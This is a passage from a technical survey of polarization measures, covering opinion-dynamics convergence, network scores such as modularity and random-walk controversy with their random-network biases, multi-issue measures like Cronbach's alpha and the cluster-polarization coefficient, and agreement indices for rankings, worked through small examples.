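The paper proves a similar general result. Any set of opinions is a mixture of basic patterns, called eigenvectors, and each round of averaging multiplies each pattern by a fixed number, its eigenvalue. The first pattern, consensus, has an eigenvalue of 1, so it persists while the others shrink. The second eigenvector shrinks most slowly, so it eventually accounts for nearly all of the remaining differences. In the chain, it assigns the four people roughly 1, 0.46, −0.46 and −1, and its eigenvalue is 0.73. If we subtract the mean and rescale the opinions to keep their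 overall size constant, they converge to the second eigenvector. Every continuous group-based measure therefore converges to the value it gives that eigenvector. The theorem requires the second eigenvalue to be larger in absolute value than the third, and the starting opinions to contain some of the second pattern.

In 2003, Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel used the same result to explain why people's views on unrelated issues line up. The pattern of disagreement depends only on the network, so every issue eventually divides the population in the same way.

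The paper calculated the limits for the Facebook networks of 100 colleges. Local agreement is about 50% when starting opinions are random. Its long-run value was above 60% in all but two networks, with a median of 94.7%. The bimodality coefficient also rose in all but five. For networks where everyone has the same number of friends, the paper estimates long-run local agreement as (1 + λ₂)/2, where λ₂ is the second eigenvalue. This formula predicts an average of 93.6% for the colleges, close to the actual 94.8%, but it is much worse at predicting which colleges score higher (a correlation of 0.39).

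### Do vanishing differences count?

Because these measures ignore scale, they stay high even when almost no disagreement is left. The average second eigenvalue of the Facebook networks was 0.871. At that rate, differences eventually shrink by about 13% per round, and 50 such rounds reduce them to a thousandth of their size. Local agreement could then be around 95% in a population whose differences no survey would detect. Dandekar and colleagues argue that by "polarization" people mean growing divergence, and by that standard a population converging on one opinion is depolarizing.

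*How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* defends this on the grounds that groups depend on relative differences. That is reasonable if people notice only which side of an issue their friends are on, but less convincing if they also notice how far apart the sides are. The experts who rated histograms for Koudenburg and colleagues often mentioned both distance and extreme opinions.

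On a given network, the two-camp and even-spread test cases normally converge to the same score on a group-based measure, because in the long run the score depends on the network and not on the starting opinions. The consensus case has no limiting score, because it has no differences of opinion to rescale. The scores are more informative in the early rounds, when the network and the starting opinions both affect them.

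Variance and disagreement have weaknesses too. Dandekar and colleagues concede that a network of two dense, opposed camps with few ties between them has low disagreement, though one might well call it polarized. Reporting both a measure of spread and local agreement would distinguish this network from one whose camps are a thousandth of the scale apart.

### Measuring whole platforms

Calculating the Friedkin–Johnsen equilibrium directly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every person, which takes time that grows with the cube of the population. In 2021, Xu and colleagues avoided the inversion and handled networks of millions of people, but only when ties were mutual. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Relevant Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Opinion Dynamics Model*, calculate expressed opinions for more than ten million people, using a method that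 also works when ties go one way, as when people follow accounts that don't follow them back.

Other methods use only part of the network. A person's expressed opinion equals the average inner opinion of the people at whom random walks from that person end. At someone with d friends, a walk stops with probability 1/(1 + d) and otherwise moves to a random friend. In the chain Ann–Ben–Cara–Dev, a walk from Ann ends at Cara or Dev one time in seven, which matches the 1/7 she expresses. *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) runs walks from a random sample of people to estimate polarization, disagreement and the other quantities. The sample size needed depends on the desired accuracy, not on the size of the network. *Sublinear-Time Algorithms for Diagonally Dominant Systems and Applications to the Friedkin-Johnsen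 Model* (2025) estimates a single person's expressed opinion without reading the whole network.

If the model is right, researchers can therefore now estimate how changing the ties between a platform's users would affect polarization among all of them. Even with a faster algorithm, they need to know every user's inner opinion, or at least that of every user the walks reach.

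## Can polarization be read from who is connected to whom?

The methods in the previous section need opinions as input, but researchers who study a platform often know only who follows whom or who shares whose posts. Many try to measure polarization from these ties alone. *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media* (Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2015) describes three steps: building a network of the people discussing a topic, splitting it into two groups with an algorithm, and scoring how separate the groups are. People mostly pass on posts they agree with, so a disputed topic should produce two clusters with few ties between them.

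### Scoring a split

Take eight people, with A to D in the left group and E to H in the right group:

```
  A                       G
  | \                   / |
  |  C --- D --- E --- F  |
  | /                   \ |
  B                       H
```

Modularity compares the number of ties inside the groups with the number we would expect if people formed ties at random:

modularity = Σ (share of ties inside the group − (share of tie ends in the group)²)

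The sum has one term for each group. The network has 9 ties, 4 of them inside the left group. Each tie has two ends, and 9 of the 18 ends belong to people on the left. If we joined ends at random, both ends of a tie would be on the left about a quarter of the time. The left group therefore contributes 4/9 − 1/4, the right group contributes the same, and modularity is 0.39. The maximum with two groups is 0.5.

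The adaptive E-I index uses densities instead. Inside each group, 4 of the 6 possible ties exist (a density of 0.67), and between the groups, 1 of the 16 possible ties exists (0.06). The index is the difference between these densities divided by their sum, or 0.83.

Garimella and colleagues propose a third measure, random-walk controversy (RWC). It marks the best-connected people on each side as influencers, here just C and F. We pick a side by tossing a coin, start at a random person on that side, and follow random ties until we reach an influencer. Walks from A, B and C always end at C. From D, half the walks go straight to C and half go to E, and half of those at E return to D. The chance p of ending at C from D therefore satisfies p = 1/2 + p/4, which gives p = 2/3. Averaged over the four starting points, a walk from the left ends at C with probability 11/12. The score is

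RWC = P(L,L) × P(R,R) − P(L,R) × P(R,L)

where P(L,R) is the probability that a walk started on the left, given that it ended on the right. The two sides mirror each other, so RWC is (11/12)² − (1/12)², or 0.83. A score of 1 means that walks never cross, and 0 means that the end of a walk gives no clue about where it started.

Guerra, Meira and colleagues (2013), in *A Measure of Polarization on Social Media Networks Based on Community Boundaries*, measure polarization using only the people on the boundary between groups. Someone is on the boundary if they have a tie to the other group and a tie to a member of their own group who has no ties to the other group. The score is the average share of boundary people's ties that lead to people off the boundary, minus 1/2. In the example, D and E are the boundary. They are tied to each other, and each has one tie to someone off the boundary, so the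 share is 1/2 for both and the score is 0.

Now suppose that C and F, the best-connected people on each side, become friends.

| Measure | Original network | With a tie between C and F |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Adaptive E-I index | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Random-walk controversy | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Boundary measure | 0 | 0.25 |

Modularity and the E-I index fall, as one would hope. The new friendship doesn't affect RWC, since every walk stops on reaching C or F. The boundary score rises, because C and F replace D and E as the boundary, and three of C's four ties lead to people off it. This fits poorly with Guerra and colleagues' own finding that polarized networks tend to have few popular people on the boundary. The example is tiny, and one tie matters much less in a large network.

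Garimella and colleagues tested several measures on 20 Twitter topics, half of them controversial. RWC best separated the controversial topics from the others. The boundary measure barely separated them in networks of retweets, and modularity also did so poorly. The test somewhat favours RWC, because Garimella and colleagues had used eight of the topics while developing their measures. On networks from earlier studies, RWC was 0.77 for American political tweets and 0.42 for political blogs. But it was 0.35 for friendships at a Brazilian university, where there was no controversy, and only 0.11 for a karate club known for its internal conflict. Garimella and colleagues suggest that the club, with 34 members, may be too small for random walks.

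### Random networks can score high

An algorithm that splits a network into two groups will produce two groups even if the network has no real division. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021) tested how much this affects eight polarization scores, including the four above, in *Separating Polarization from Noise*. They used 203 Twitter networks, most of them from the 2019 Finnish election. They shuffled each network so that everyone kept the same number of ties but was connected to random partners, then ran the splitting algorithm again and recalculated the scores.

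A network about a British election debate had an RWC of 0.57, and its shuffled versions averaged 0.27. A network about a Finnish law on transgender rights had an RWC of 0.68, but its shuffled versions averaged 0.74. A few people in that network had very many ties, and such hubs can keep a random walk on the side where it starts. In networks with fewer than four ties per person, RWC still averaged about 0.45 after shuffling. None of the eight scores was reliably zero for random networks.

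The splitting algorithm explains part of this. It searches for two large groups with as few ties between them as possible, and sparse networks nearly always have such a split. In simulated random networks split this way, modularity reached about 0.5. Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, instead assigned people in random networks to two groups at random, and modularity averaged 0.

RWC stayed above zero even when groups were assigned by chance, so it must have another source of bias. Preti and colleagues trace it to walks that start at an influencer, which end immediately on the side where they started. If 10% of people are influencers and walks from everyone else are equally likely to end on either side, 55% of walks end on the side where they started, and RWC is 0.55² − 0.45², or 0.10. In their simulations with 10% influencers, RWC was about 0.11.

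### Subtracting a random baseline

Salloum and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the average score of the shuffled networks:

corrected score = observed score − average score after shuffling

The debate network keeps 0.30 of its 0.57, while the network about the law drops to −0.06.

To see whether this helps, they compared the scores with labels based on the content of tweets. A researcher had labeled 183 of the networks before the main analysis by reading samples of tweets for signs such as us-versus-them language, and the other 20 already had labels. If we pick one polarized and one non-polarized network at random, the uncorrected scores put them in the right order 60% to 77% of the time, depending on the measure. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the correction improved accuracy by 38% to 220%. For an average of all eight measures, the success rate rose from 71% to 87%.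 The choice of measure mattered much less after the correction, and the simple E-I indices were among the best. The labels are only an indirect sign of polarization, but they don't depend on the network's structure, so the improvement is credible evidence that the correction helps.

Preti and colleagues object that the correction is arbitrary, because a researcher has to choose which features of the network to preserve and whether to split the shuffled networks again or keep the original groups. They also show that it can distort scores that were already right. In a ring of people with one half red and the other half blue, the correction lowers several scores even though the groups are almost completely separate. Salloum and colleagues concede that corrected scores are harder to interpret, and suggest reporting the observed score alongside the random average instead. The correction seems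 better suited to sorting networks than to measuring how polarized any one of them is.

DSP, the measure that Preti and colleagues propose, has a built-in baseline, because it averages about 0 in random networks with randomly assigned groups. It treats everyone as a possible source of information, which spreads by random walks. For each person, it compares the share of information that comes from their own side with the share from the other, using weights that cancel the effect of group size. Suppose nine red people and one blue person are all tied to each other. A red person gets 8/9 of their information from red sources and 1/9 from blue. DSP multiplies the first share by 1/9 and the second by 8/9, so the difference is 0. The score approaches 1/2 when information never crosses between two groups. On Salloum and colleagues' Finnish networks, however, DSP distinguished polarized from non-polarized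 networks only about as well as RWC did.

### Combining ties with opinions

All of these scores stay the same whether the two groups disagree slightly or completely. Hohmann, Devriendt and Coscia (2023), in *Quantifying ideological polarization on a network using generalized Euclidean distance*, therefore use both ties and opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1. Their measure is

δ = √((o⁺ − o⁻)ᵀ L† (o⁺ − o⁻))

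Here o⁺ lists the positive opinions, with 0 for everyone else, and o⁻ lists the absolute values of the negative opinions in the same way, so o⁺ − o⁻ is the list of everyone's opinions. L† is the pseudoinverse of the graph Laplacian L from the previous section. L has no ordinary inverse because it turns any list of equal numbers into zeros. The pseudoinverse undoes L for lists that add up to zero, and it also turns equal numbers into zeros, so consensus scores 0 on every network.

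δ can be calculated without matrices by treating opinion as something that flows along the ties, from people above the average to people below it, until everyone is at the average. The smallest possible sum of squared flows is δ².

In the two friendship chains from earlier, Ann and Ben are at −1 and Cara and Dev are at 1. In the chain Ann–Ben–Cara–Dev, Dev passes 1 unit to Cara, Cara passes 2 to Ben, and Ben passes 1 to Ann, so δ is √(1 + 4 + 1), or 2.45. In the chain Ann–Cara–Ben–Dev, Cara passes 1 unit to Ann, Dev passes 1 to Ben, and nothing crosses the middle tie, so δ is √2, or 1.41. The chain with two separate camps scores higher on δ, whereas it scored lower on the formula that adds up differences across ties.

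Variance is 1 in both chains, so it cannot distinguish them. Purely structural scores such as modularity and RWC do not take the size of opinions into account. If everyone's opinion shrinks to a tenth of its size, these scores do not change, but δ also shrinks to a tenth. δ also changes with the friendship between C and F, which RWC did not detect. With the left group of eight people at −1 and the right group at 1, that tie lowers δ from 6.2 to 3.6.

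Hohmann and colleagues ran similar tests on simulated networks of 1,000 people. When they moved opinions from the centre to the extremes in a network without groups, δ nearly quadrupled, while RWC and assortativity stayed flat. Assortativity is the correlation between the opinions of people who share a tie. They then kept extreme opinions fixed and separated the population into eight communities of like-minded people, and δ rose about fivefold. Finally, they cut the ties between communities with distant opinions, so that the communities formed a sequence from one extreme to the other. This roughly tripled δ but hardly changed assortativity, which depends only on direct ties. In networks of the US House of Representatives that linked members who often voted alike, δ rose from about 1 in the early 1980s to more than 8 in 2013–2015.

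Still, δ resembles a measure of dispersion. If everyone has a tie to everyone else, it equals the standard deviation of opinions, so like variance it can give an even spread of opinions a higher score than two tight, moderate camps. Unlike variance, δ also depends on how far apart people with different opinions are in the network. It has no upper limit, and it is undefined when the network splits into two unconnected parts, which is arguably the most polarized case. Computing δ with the pseudoinverse becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 people, but *Fast Node Vector Distance Computations using Laplacian Solvers* (2023) avoids calculating the pseudoinverse and gets practically the same scores for three sessions of Congress, with errors of around 10⁻⁸.

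### More than two groups

Modularity works for any number of groups, but it is higher when a network is split into more separate groups. For k equal groups with no ties between them, it is 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two groups, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The Esteban–Ray measure for social groups falls as the number of equal groups grows. Preti and colleagues extend DSP by comparing each person's own group with everyone else. They give the extended measure's maximum as roughly 1/k, but their formula yields about 1 − 1/k, the same as modularity. If a researcher considers a split into two camps the most polarized case, neither modularity nor the extended DSP is suitable for comparing networks with different numbers of groups.

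Letting the algorithm choose the number of groups also gives it more ways to find patterns in noise, so Salloum and colleagues expect random networks to score even higher. *Quantifying Multipolar Polarization* (2024) starts from opinions instead. It gives each group its own list of opinions, calculates the generalized Euclidean distance between each pair of lists, and averages the distances.

### When do separate groups hold opposed views?

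Anyone who infers polarization from network ties assumes that a tie expresses affinity, that the split the algorithm finds corresponds to real sides, and that separate sides hold opposed views.

Whether ties express affinity depends on which kind a researcher collects. Garimella and colleagues cite a study of the 2010 US midterm elections that found a sharp partisan divide in who retweeted whom, but not in who mentioned whom. People often mention opponents to argue with them. Some newer measures use hostile ties as well as friendly ones. *Linking Scalar-Intensity Language to Structural Polarization with Validated Signed-Network Measures* (2026) tested five of them on artificial networks with two hidden camps. All five scores tended to fall as errors in the ties' signs (friendly or hostile) blurred the camps, though some fell much more consistently than others.

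The split is least reliable when one side is small. *Whose Polarization Is It?* (Stępień, Janik and colleagues, 2026) compared eight scores on simulated networks with a majority and a minority. When the minority was at most a fifth the size of the majority, only the Esteban–Ray measure, which ignores network ties, detected polarization within the minority at least 80% of the time. Five of the eight scores also rated minorities as more polarized than majorities generated by the same rules.

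The last assumption is the weakest. Morales and colleagues point out that two separate groups may share an opinion, and Guerra and colleagues found that networks without any controversy can also divide into fairly modular communities. In an experiment, Stępień and colleagues rewired networks of calls and texts among about 190 students so that students with similar parental incomes were increasingly tied to each other. Income was almost unrelated to the students' opinions, which stayed the same throughout. Modularity, with groups found from the ties alone, rose sharply. The Esteban–Ray score did not change, and the scores that combine opinions with ties mostly changed very little. The rise in modularity counts as polarization if polarization is defined as segregation, but it doesn't show whether the students disagreed.

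A score that uses opinions also depends on the network in another way, because people influence each other's opinions. In simulations with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the majority's size and ties explained up to an eighth of the variation in a minority's score, even though the minority's own ties and inner opinions followed the same rules throughout. Stępień and colleagues treat this as unfair to minorities but acknowledge that this is an assumption. If the majority has changed what the minority expresses, a measure of expressed opinions should reflect that change.

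## How is polarization measured over many questions at once?

Nearly all the measures so far give each person one position on one scale, but surveys usually ask about many issues. Scoring each issue separately and averaging the results can miss a division completely. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, illustrate this with a population that has opinions about colour and shape. Half the people prefer green and half yellow, while half prefer circles and half triangles. Two very different societies fit this description:

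| | Green circle | Green triangle | Yellow circle | Yellow triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated answers | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Aligned answers | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The first society is evenly spread, with every combination of answers equally common, and the second is divided into two camps. Any measure that takes one question at a time gives them the same score, because each question splits 50–50 in both. The average distance between people doesn't distinguish them either, because two people picked at random differ on an average of 1 question in both societies.

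### Alignment between issues

The two societies differ in **issue alignment**, the extent to which a person's answer to one question predicts their answers to others. Political scientists also call it constraint, a term from a 1964 essay by Philip Converse. *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson, 1996) lists it as one of four dimensions of polarization, along with the spread of opinions, their bimodality and their link to social identities such as race or religion.

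DiMaggio and colleagues defend including constraint, the degree to which opinions on different issues are linked, with a thought experiment. Suppose everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but chooses which extreme by flipping a coin. Each issue alone would be as polarized as possible, but nobody could organize a movement around more than one issue at a time, because about half the people who agreed on one issue would disagree on the next. They expect this to produce gridlock rather than civil strife. They treat constraint as necessary but not sufficient for an interesting kind of polarization.

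To measure it they use Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether the items of a test belong together. For K questions,

alpha = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of people's total scores)

If we code the answers as +1 and −1, each evenly split question has a variance of 1. In the society with unrelated answers, total scores have a variance of 2, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/2) = 0. In the aligned society, everyone's total is +2 or −2, so the variance is 4 and alpha is 1. DiMaggio and colleagues found no change in alpha across a broad range of social issues in American surveys from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, although it rose among questions about abortion.

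Baldassarri and Gelman followed 47 issues in American election surveys from 1972 to 2004. Few questions appeared in every survey, so they tracked correlations within 1,054 pairs of issues instead of the answers themselves. The average correlation between two issues was only 0.15, and it rose by 0.02 per decade. The average correlation between an issue and party identification was 0.17, and it rose faster, by 0.05 per decade overall and 0.08 for moral issues. In 2004, only 6% of respondents were Republicans who called themselves conservative and took conservative positions on abortion, affirmative action and health insurance.

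They conclude that voters mostly sorted themselves into the party that suited them, without making their opinions more consistent. This sorting can mislead anyone who measures polarization by the gap between the parties' average opinions. Suppose half a population holds opinion 0 and half holds opinion 1, and 60% of each half supports the party on its own side. The parties' average opinions are then 0.4 and 0.6. If that share rises to 90%, the averages move to 0.1 and 0.9, although nobody's opinion has changed.

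Later research suggests that opinions on different issues have become more aligned too. According to *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, a Niskanen Center interview about such research, the public no longer appears as "innocent of ideology" as Converse thought.

Correlations are limited too, because they don't refer to groups. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) point out in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* that correlations can rise when three or more ideological groups form, or when more people adopt a single ideology. Starnini and colleagues also distinguish alignment from polarization on single issues, and call the combination "hyper-polarization".

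### The variance of distances

In *Small Worlds and Cultural Polarization*, Flache and Macy (2011) measured polarization as the variance of the distances between pairs of people's opinions. In a society of two tight, opposed camps, any two people are either very close or very far apart, so the distances vary a lot. If everyone agrees, every distance is 0 and so is the variance.

With colour and shape, two random people in the aligned society are equally likely to differ on 0 or 2 questions, so the variance is 1. When the answers are unrelated, two people differ on 0, 1 or 2 questions with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the variance is 1/2.

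The same reasoning works for K evenly split questions. If the questions are fully aligned, the distance is 0 or K, and its variance is K²/4. If they are independent, the distance is distributed like the number of heads in K fair coin flips, with variance K/4. Independent questions therefore score 1/K as much as fully aligned ones.

Most populations are somewhere in between. For these, we can calculate the variance from the covariance matrix C of the answers, again coded as +1 and −1. For evenly split questions, C has 1s on the diagonal and the correlation between each pair of questions elsewhere.

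1. Multiply two people's answers to each question. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ.
2. Add up the products. The sum, S, is the number of agreements minus the number of differences. If they differ on d questions, S = K − 2d, so the variance of d is a quarter of the variance of S.
3. When every question splits evenly, S averages 0, so its variance is the average of S². Squaring S gives one term for every ordered pair of questions k and l, which is the first person's answers to k and l multiplied together, times the same product for the second person.
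4. Each person's product averages C_kl, the entry of C for those two questions. Since we picked the two people independently, the term averages C_kl².

The sum of all the squared entries of C is the trace of C² (the sum of its diagonal entries), so

variance of distances = trace(C²) / 4

If the questions are fully aligned, all K² correlations are 1 or −1, and the formula gives K²/4. If they are independent, only the K correlations on the diagonal are nonzero, and it gives K/4. Because the formula squares the correlations, it doesn't matter which answer to a question we code as +1. Cronbach's alpha and average correlations do depend on this coding, so researchers who use them first have to decide which answer is the conservative one.

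If some questions split unevenly, the variance also depends on the list m of average answers, and the numerator becomes trace(C²) + 2mᵀCm. A single question that splits 90–10 scores 0.15, compared with 0.25 for an even split.

*SimPol* (2026), which simulates belief systems in European countries, describes a fall in the "effective dimensionality" of opinions as a possible sign of ideological polarization. One common way to count effective dimensions is to divide the square of the trace of C by the trace of C². For evenly split questions, this gives K dimensions when answers are independent and 1 when they are fully aligned. The formula for the variance of distances then reduces to K²/4 divided by the number of effective dimensions.

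Unlike a question-by-question average, the measure can rate mild but consistent disagreement above extreme but disorganized disagreement. In a society with two mild camps, half the people answer "disagree" to everything and half answer "agree", two steps apart on a five-point scale. If the full width of the scale counts as 1, the camps are K/2 apart over K questions and score K²/16, while the coin-flipping society scores K/4. With more than four questions, the mild camps score higher. Young and colleagues use a similar pair of societies to argue against averaging the variances of separate issues, which always gives the coin-flippers the higher score.

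Even on a single scale from 0 to 1, the variance of distances behaves differently from the variance of opinions. It is 0.056 for an even spread and rises to 0.063 if the population gathers into two equally spaced camps, 0.060 for three and 0.059 for four, whereas Wolfson's index fell when the number of camps was odd. But the increases are small, and on the five-point scale used earlier the evenly spread population still scores higher than the moderate camps, at 0.09 compared with 0.06. Small differences within a camp also have little effect on the measure. When half of each of two opposite camps moves inwards by 0.01, it falls only from 0.25 to 0.24, while the Esteban–Ray score dropped by half.

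### Does adding questions reduce polarization?

In simulations by Flache and Macy, people pulled their friends' opinions closer if they mostly agreed and pushed them away if they mostly disagreed. Polarization was lower when people cared about more issues. That would suggest that real societies could reduce polarization by broadening public debate so that people find something to agree on.

Turner and Smaldino (2018), in *Paths to Polarization*, suspected that the measure was responsible. In this model, opinions usually end up at the extremes, and K issues offer 2^K combinations of extreme opinions. To test their suspicion, they left out social influence and placed 100 people at random combinations. The original model divides distances by the number of issues, so complete polarization always scores 1. On that scale, the random populations averaged about 1/K, and they prove that this is exact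 in a very large population. The full simulations followed the same curve closely, but with some long-range friendships in the network, polarization was above 1/K for two to four issues and below it for five or more.

Turner and Smaldino concede that one might call this a flaw in the measure, but they think it reasonable to consider a community with a wider variety of views less polarized. That seems right for two populations that answered the same questions. It is much less convincing when the populations answered different numbers of questions, because a researcher could lower a country's score just by adding questions about unrelated matters.

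Cronbach's alpha has the opposite problem. The table assumes evenly split yes/no questions with a correlation of 0.15 between every pair, the average that Baldassarri and Gelman found.

| Number of questions | Cronbach's alpha | Variance of distances, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 12% |
| 47 | 0.89 | 4% |

With 47 questions, alpha suggests a highly coherent public and the variance of distances suggests hardly any polarization, even though the correlations between questions are the same as with fewer questions. Both measures can safely be compared over time if the questions stay the same, as they did for DiMaggio and colleagues. Otherwise, the average squared correlation between different questions is a better choice because it doesn't depend on the number of questions.

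### How much of the variation is between groups?

Another approach is to sort people into groups and ask how much of their disagreement the groups account for. Mehlhaff (2023), in *A Group-Based Approach to Measuring Polarization*, calls this share the cluster-polarization coefficient (CPC):

CPC = 1 − WSS/TSS

TSS, the total sum of squares, adds up everyone's squared distance from the population's average position, over all questions. WSS, the within-cluster sum of squares, adds up everyone's squared distance from their own group's average instead. The groups can be political parties or clusters that an algorithm finds in the data. The CPC is biased upwards in small samples, so Mehlhaff multiplies WSS/TSS by (n − J)/(n − JG), where n is the number of people, J the number of questions and G the number of groups.

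Mehlhaff compares the coefficient with the two most common measures in political science, using four simulated populations with two groups each:

| Groups | Difference between averages | Variance | CPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close together, loose | 4.07 | 8.33 | 0.50 |
| Close together, tight | 4.01 | 4.27 | 0.94 |
| Far apart, loose | 9.92 | 28.68 | 0.86 |
| Far apart, tight | 9.96 | 25.06 | 0.99 |

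When groups tighten, the difference between their averages hardly changes, and variance falls. Only the CPC rises both when groups tighten and when they move apart. But it also scores the tight groups that are close together higher than the loose groups that are far apart. Neither the CPC nor the bimodality coefficient depends on the overall width of the distribution. If there are just two opinions and each counts as a group, neither measure depends on how many people hold each one. Mehlhaff acknowledges that outliers and very unequal groups can affect the CPC.

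Results on real data are encouraging but uneven. Using estimates of US legislators' positions on two dimensions, Mehlhaff checked whether each measure rises and falls with party unity, the share of legislators who vote with their party when the parties oppose each other. In the House, the correlation was 0.95 for the CPC and −0.83 for variance. In the Senate, it was 0.09 for the CPC and −0.93 for variance, so the CPC did better but had almost no relationship with party unity. Across political elites in six countries, the CPC matched expert judgments best, with Spain the most polarized and Germany and Italy the least. In surveys of how people feel about parties, the CPC was the only one of the three measures to rise with the share who feel very close to their own party.

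For the six countries, Mehlhaff chose the number of clusters by looking at the distributions and used a statistical check to support the choice. The number of clusters can change the CPC considerably. In the colour and shape example, with answers coded as +1 and −1, everyone's squared distance from the overall average is 2. If the answers are unrelated and we divide people by colour, their squared distance from their group's average is 1, because they still differ on shape, so the CPC is 0.5. If we allow four clusters, each combination of answers gets its own cluster, which leaves no variation within clusters and makes the CPC 1. Mehlhaff's correction doesn't change this, because it multiplies the WSS, which is zero.

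For K evenly split yes/no questions, the measures give the following scores:

| | Consensus | Evenly spread | Two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0 | K/2 | K/2 |
| Variance of distances | 0 | K/4 | K²/4 |
| CPC with two clusters | undefined | 1/K | 1 |
| CPC with a cluster for every combination | undefined | 1 | 1 |

An algorithm limited to two clusters can split the evenly spread population no better than by people's answers to a single question. The ratio between the evenly spread and two-camp cases is then 1/K, the same as for the variance of distances.

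Young and colleagues always use two clusters, because they take polarization to mean division into two opposites. Instead of a single number, they report the distance between the clusters, the spread within them, and how equal they are in size. This keeps the information about distance and size that the CPC discards. In American election surveys from 1988 to 2024, they found that polarization had increased, mainly because the clusters moved apart between 2008 and 2020. The University of Cambridge, where most of the team works, puts the total increase at 64% and attributes most of it to the liberal side becoming more progressive. Baldassarri and Gelman found little change, but their data end in 2004, so the two findings are compatible.

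If the algorithm always uses two clusters, it finds two even where there are three, or none. For example, cutting a bell curve in half at the mean gives a CPC of 0.64, although there are no separate groups. Network researchers had the same problem when their algorithms split random networks.

### Rankings as answers to questions

A voter who ranks a, b and c also answers three yes/no questions: whether a is above b, whether a is above c, and whether b is above c. The swap distance between two voters is the number of these questions they answer differently, which is the distance this section has used for yes/no questions.

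The difference is that a voter's answers have to be consistent. Three yes/no questions allow eight combinations of answers, but three candidates can be ranked in only six ways. The other two combinations are circular, such as a above b, b above c and c above a. With four candidates, six questions allow 64 combinations, but only 24 are rankings. The answers are therefore related even when every ranking is equally common. With three candidates, two of the three rankings that put a above b also put a above c. So the covariance formula needs a different baseline for rankings than K/4. A measure that scores each pair of candidates separately can also miss opposed camps, as it would with colour and shape.

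## Why do agreement indices for rankings miss opposed camps?

The most studied index for rankings is the agreement index, A, which averages the gap between the shares of voters on the two sides over all pairs of candidates. For the 11 voters from the first section, the gaps are:

| Pair | Voters on each side | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 4 prefer a, 7 prefer b | 3/11 |
| a and c | 5 prefer a, 6 prefer c | 1/11 |
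| b and c | 5 prefer b, 6 prefer c | 1/11 |

The average is 5/33, or about 0.15, so there is little agreement. But the index does not reveal the two blocs, one putting c first and the other putting c last. Here is a second profile of 11 voters with the same score:

| Ranking | a b c | a c b | b a c | b c a | c a b | c b a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second profile | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

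In the second profile, voters use all six rankings, and four voters put c in the middle. Yet the majorities are again 7 to 4, 6 to 5 and 6 to 5.

### One measure, two interpretations

Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2012), in *Measuring the Cohesiveness of Preferences*, the manuscript of their 2013 article, prove that the agreement index is the only measure of cohesiveness with five properties:

- **Neutrality:** renaming the candidates does not change the score.
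- **Replication invariance:** replacing every voter with the same number of copies does not change it either.
- **Full range:** some profile scores 0 and some profile scores 1.
- **Monotonicity:** suppose the voters agree about every pair except x and y, and most of the others prefer x. If a voter who ranks y directly above x swaps the two, the score rises.
- **Strong independence:** if at least half the voters already prefer x to y, such a swap changes the score by the same amount however large the majority is and however people rank the other candidates.

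The last property is the most restrictive. Among ten voters, going from a 5–5 split to 6–4 must raise measured agreement by the same amount as going from 8–2 to 9–1. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz characterize a wider family of measures that relaxes this requirement. One member averages the squares of the gaps, so the first change raises a pair's squared gap by 0.04 and the second raises it by 0.28. Another gives more weight to changes when opinion is closely divided. But every measure in the family depends only on the gaps, so none can distinguish the two profiles of 11 voters.

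*Measuring polarization in preferences* (Can, Ozkes and Storcken, 2015) proposes adding up antagonisms over pairs of candidates. An earlier version, in Özkes's thesis *Essays in Collective Decision-Making* (2014), also uses neutrality, replication invariance and, under another name, strong independence. Instead of the article's other two properties, it uses **regularity**, which requires a polarization score of 0 for consensus and 1 for two equal camps with opposite rankings.

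Only one measure meets these requirements. Suppose three voters rank a b c and three rank c b a. Making the second camp match the first takes three swaps per voter, or nine in total. Each swap either breaks a tie or enlarges a majority, so all nine must reduce polarization by the same amount. Polarization must fall from 1 to 0, so each swap lowers it by 1/9. Extending this argument to other profiles gives 1 − A, which is 28/33, or about 0.85, for both profiles of 11 voters.

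The two characterizations therefore use the same arithmetic but differ in what they assume about the lowest level of agreement. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz derive which profile is least cohesive from their axioms rather than specifying it in advance, and they admit that the answer is open to debate. Özkes and his co-authors stipulate that two opposed camps are the most polarized case. Their regularity condition requires two camps to get the maximum score, but it allows other profiles to get it too. Although they argue that polarization isn't necessarily the opposite of consensus, their measure is exactly the opposite of Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz's.

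### Why two camps and an even spread get the same score

In the two-camp case, half of the voters rank the candidates in the reverse order of the other half. The camps disagree about every pair of candidates, so voters split 50–50 on each pair.

In the evenly spread case, where every ranking is equally common, half the voters again put x above y and half put y above x. This is because reversing the order pairs each ranking that has x above y with exactly one that has y above x, so there are equally many of each.

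Any index calculated only from pairwise majorities uses the same numbers in both cases, so it gives both the same score. The agreement index gives both 0. Squaring the gaps still produces equal scores, and so does giving some pairs more weight than others, as *Do we agree?* (Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz, 2010) does. These indices also can't distinguish either case from any other profile in which each ranking is as common as its reverse.

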